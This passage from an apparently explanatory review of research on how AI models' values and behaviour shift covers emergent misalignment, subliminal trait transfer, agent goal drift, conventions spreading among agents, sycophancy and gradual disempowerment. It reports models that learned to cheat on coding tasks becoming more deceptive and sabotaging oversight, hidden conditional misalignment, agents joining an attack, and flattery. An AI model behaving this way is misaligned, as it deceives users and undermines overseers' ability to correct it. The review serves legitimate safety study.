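Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that explanation. They fine-tuned six models on harmful examples and tested them on 822 questions from real users. The closer a question was to the harmful examples in a model's representations before fine-tuning, the more harmful the model's answer was afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing only the format of the examples, from advice to code or the reverse, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent, a larger effect than formatting should have if the models' character had really changed.

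Of the evidence on later learning, these experiments come closest to showing changed values, because the new behaviour persists after training and appears in unrelated subjects. But it appears much more in some subjects than in others, so the word "values" may suggest more consistency than the models have. The training data were also deliberately bad. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

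### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers often train a new model on text that an older one has written. This is the nearest AI equivalent of vertical and oblique transmission, and the new model can pick up more than its developer intended. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone and asked it about its favourite animal. Students chose cats unusually often if their teacher had been told to love cats, an effect Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists misalignment among the traits that students can inherit this way.

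Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, meaning that both started from the same parameters. When they do, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its parameters in the teacher's direction, which can affect its answers on other subjects. That would make subliminal learning more like inheritance from a parent than like learning from an unrelated teacher.

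In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition on thousands of students from two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

| Teacher and student | Students with a transfer | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
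| Same Pythia model | 97 per cent | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different order of training data | 47 per cent | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19 per cent | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 per cent | 2.5 points |

Transfer still happens without a shared base model, since even the last two rows are well above chance, but it is far weaker. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a Llama student in only a few per cent. Transfer between unrelated models is closer to oblique transmission, and ordinary prose seems to carry preferences between them more easily than numbers do.

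The effect arises partly because a preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher uses most. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. A filter for words about animals would not flag such data.

It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving its original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same restriction, but Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model without LoRA.

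Nief and colleagues also showed that the preference can depend on a single line of text. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal about 9 per cent of the time. After training on a wolf lover's numbers, it did so about 50 per cent of the time if the conversation began with the same standard instruction as the training data ("You are Qwen..."), but only 13 per cent of the time without it. Because the preference largely disappears without that instruction, it is better described as a change in behaviour than as a change in values.

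### Long tasks and stored memory

A model can also change course during a task without any change to its parameters. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund, while news and stakeholder messages pushed them to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift from 0, when the whole budget was in stocks that served the assigned goal, to 1, when it was all in stocks that served the competing goal. They ran each experiment ten times.

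GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its assigned goal during the 30 steps. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models GPT-4o-mini's record after it had drifted and asked them to take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason before they answer did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

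This looks more like a failure to act on a goal than a change of goal. In a related test, several models recognized that the goal had changed and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the stocks they already held. When the researchers repeated the experiment with agents that ranked patients in an emergency room, the record of an earlier agent had a different influence.

An agent's own past can have a similar effect. In another version of the experiment, the assigned goal changed from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, so the old goal was probably not a lasting value of the underlying model.

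These changes end when the conversation ends, unless an agent stores them. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with no stored memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Biased memories led every model tested to make worse choices when using software tools, even when only a small fraction of the memories it retrieved were biased. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored information about a user had a medium to large effect on the reasoning models gave for their advice. The study measured only written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

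Shortening an agent's memory does not reliably reverse its drift from its usual persona. Agents that write software for many hours periodically replace the conversation so far with a summary. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 such summaries and found that, on average, they barely changed how far the agents had drifted. The measured drift was mostly in tone and in how models described themselves, which is weak evidence about their goals. A developer could still delete the record and recover the original model, so all of this is evidence of changed behaviour.

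### Conventions that spread between agents

Horizontal transmission requires models to learn from one another as equals. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game, played in groups of 24 agents that were all copies of the same model. In each game, two agents picked at random each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five games, but no information that it belonged to a larger group.

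For three of the four models tested, nearly every member of a group was using the same letter after about 15 rounds, where a round covers many games across the whole group. Groups of the fourth model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference between them. In one example, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. They picked M about 51 per cent of the time at first and about 56 per cent by their third game, because they responded differently to equivalent histories of wins and losses. Each further success with M made it more common. A developer who tested these agents one at a time before release would have missed this bias.

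The researchers also added agents that always used a different letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results could reflect the models' training data. The naming game is a well-known experiment, and a model trained on descriptions of it may reproduce the expected outcome. This explains well why the groups reached agreement, but less well why particular letters won, or why one stubborn agent was enough in one group while another needed a two-thirds majority.

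The experiment shows that behaviour can spread between agents, but not that values can. Agents earned points for matching and lost nothing by giving up a letter, whereas couples who follow a small-family norm may give up something they want. A closer test would reward agents for agreeing on a practice that conflicts with their training, then check whether they kept to it with new partners after the rewards stopped.

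### Whether models copy high-status sources

The prestige account of falling birth rates depends on people copying those they admire. AI models also seem to give some sources more weight than others. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers after seeing other people's. Larger groups had more influence, but describing a group as experts mattered more than its size.

Authority made no clear difference in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), which tested whether eight models would follow a stated norm. They conformed 80 to 88 per cent of the time, whether the norm came from an executive order or from a few people's casual remarks. The two results are compatible if models treat an expert's answer as evidence about a question of fact but follow almost any norm they hear about.

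Status also had little effect when it conflicted with ability. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes deferred to a partner with higher status. But when the weaker of two models received the higher status, each deferred to the other about 75 per cent of the time.

None of this shows that models have a prestige bias, because they could just be using information sensibly. A stricter test would look for influence outside a source's expertise, as the experiment with the Ming dynasty expert did. Researchers could let a model work with a highly rated programmer that has an unrelated habit, such as ignoring privacy rules, and see whether the model adopts the habit.

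### Agent communities and joint action

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers study contact between agents outside the laboratory. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found little sign that Moltbook's agents influenced one another. By then more than two million had registered. The average subject matter of their posts soon stabilized, but individual posts still varied widely. Agents mostly ignored feedback and did not become more like those they talked to, and none stayed influential for long. What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model and initial instructions.

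Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a very different conclusion after following 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of their particular communities and enforced them on others. Both conclusions could be right if agents learned how to post in a given forum without changing their preferred topics. But the reflection problem applies here too. Agents in the same forum may write alike because they have read the same earlier posts, or because similar models with similar instructions joined it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the whole network was a thin imitation of how people behave online.

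The same question arises when agents cause harm together. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages and joined in an attack. Joint action alone is better evidence of coordination than of a spreading norm, because messages can spread a norm but can also just help agents with the same task divide up the work. To show that a norm had spread, researchers would need evidence that agents that read the messages became more willing to attack than similar agents that did not, and that they remained so in a different task.

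### What users reward

Users can also influence which behaviour survives. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later explained that one of the changes in the update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt it was slightly off.

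In this case, later training reinforced behaviour by a criterion other than the one the developer cared about. OpenAI chose to use the ratings but did not intend the flattery that resulted. The case does not show whether the model came to value approval or only learned a style that people rated highly. It does show that a developer can quickly reverse a change once people notice it. Users could see the flattery in ordinary conversations, but they might not notice if a model became slightly less honest about difficult subjects.

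### Whether AI could come to shape culture

Influence can also run from AI to people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that human culture has served people fairly well partly because it could not exist without them. People had to create ideas, judge them and pass them on, so a practice that ruined its followers tended to disappear. If AI systems write more of what people read, decide what to recommend and increasingly exchange ideas with each other, practices could spread because they suit AI systems, even if they harm people.

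There is some evidence for one step in this argument. Laurito, Kulveit and others reported in 2025 that language models favour text written by language models over text written by people. If models help decide which articles or products people see, that preference would become an unintended selection criterion. But people could still reject what the models recommended, and companies that want to keep their customers have a reason to notice.

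*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose control. That assumption is questionable because AI development depends on working economies and governments. If AI seriously weakened them, the resulting crisis could slow AI development or lead people to restrict it. This objection casts doubt on whether the process would run smoothly to its end, but much less on whether it could begin.

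The decline in fertility suggests a different objection, that human participation does not guarantee that culture serves any particular goal. The small-family norm spread entirely through people, yet it reduced their genetic fitness. Human participation may still prevent outcomes that people themselves dislike, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing that protection.

### What developers can detect and correct

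Developers can sometimes detect a change before it affects a model's answers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mix of good and bad examples, the "toxic persona" pattern became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the data was bad, while the model still scored 0 per cent on their test of misaligned behaviour. They suggest using such patterns as an early warning. But they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and studied a short period of training, so an unfamiliar problem after months of learning would be harder to find.

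*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a way to find inherited traits without knowing what they are. If several student models learn different tasks from the same teacher, what they learn about the tasks will differ, but a hidden trait should change each student in almost the same way. Researchers can therefore look for the shared change and remove it.

Misalignment can look easy to correct. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, its share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well.

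*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary tests can exaggerate this success. Models that had learned to write insecure code passed the usual tests after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, but they still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the original coding tasks. Models trained from the start on a mix of insecure code and good conversations had the same problem. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

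| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Answers in Python format, 20% insecure code | Answers in Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Anthropic has used another method, inoculation prompting, on its own models. During training, the developer tells the model that a normally unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, is acceptable in this case. This makes the model less likely to generalise from that behaviour to misbehaving elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found that the method prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that prompts resembling the inoculation could still trigger it, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when models learned from their own answers.

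The effects of good training can persist too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, the normal, safety-trained version became much less misaligned than a version without safety training. But safety training made no clear difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers written in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier behaviour matters more when it learns from answers it produces itself. If so, an agent that learns from its own work may keep its original values better than one that learns from text written by other models.
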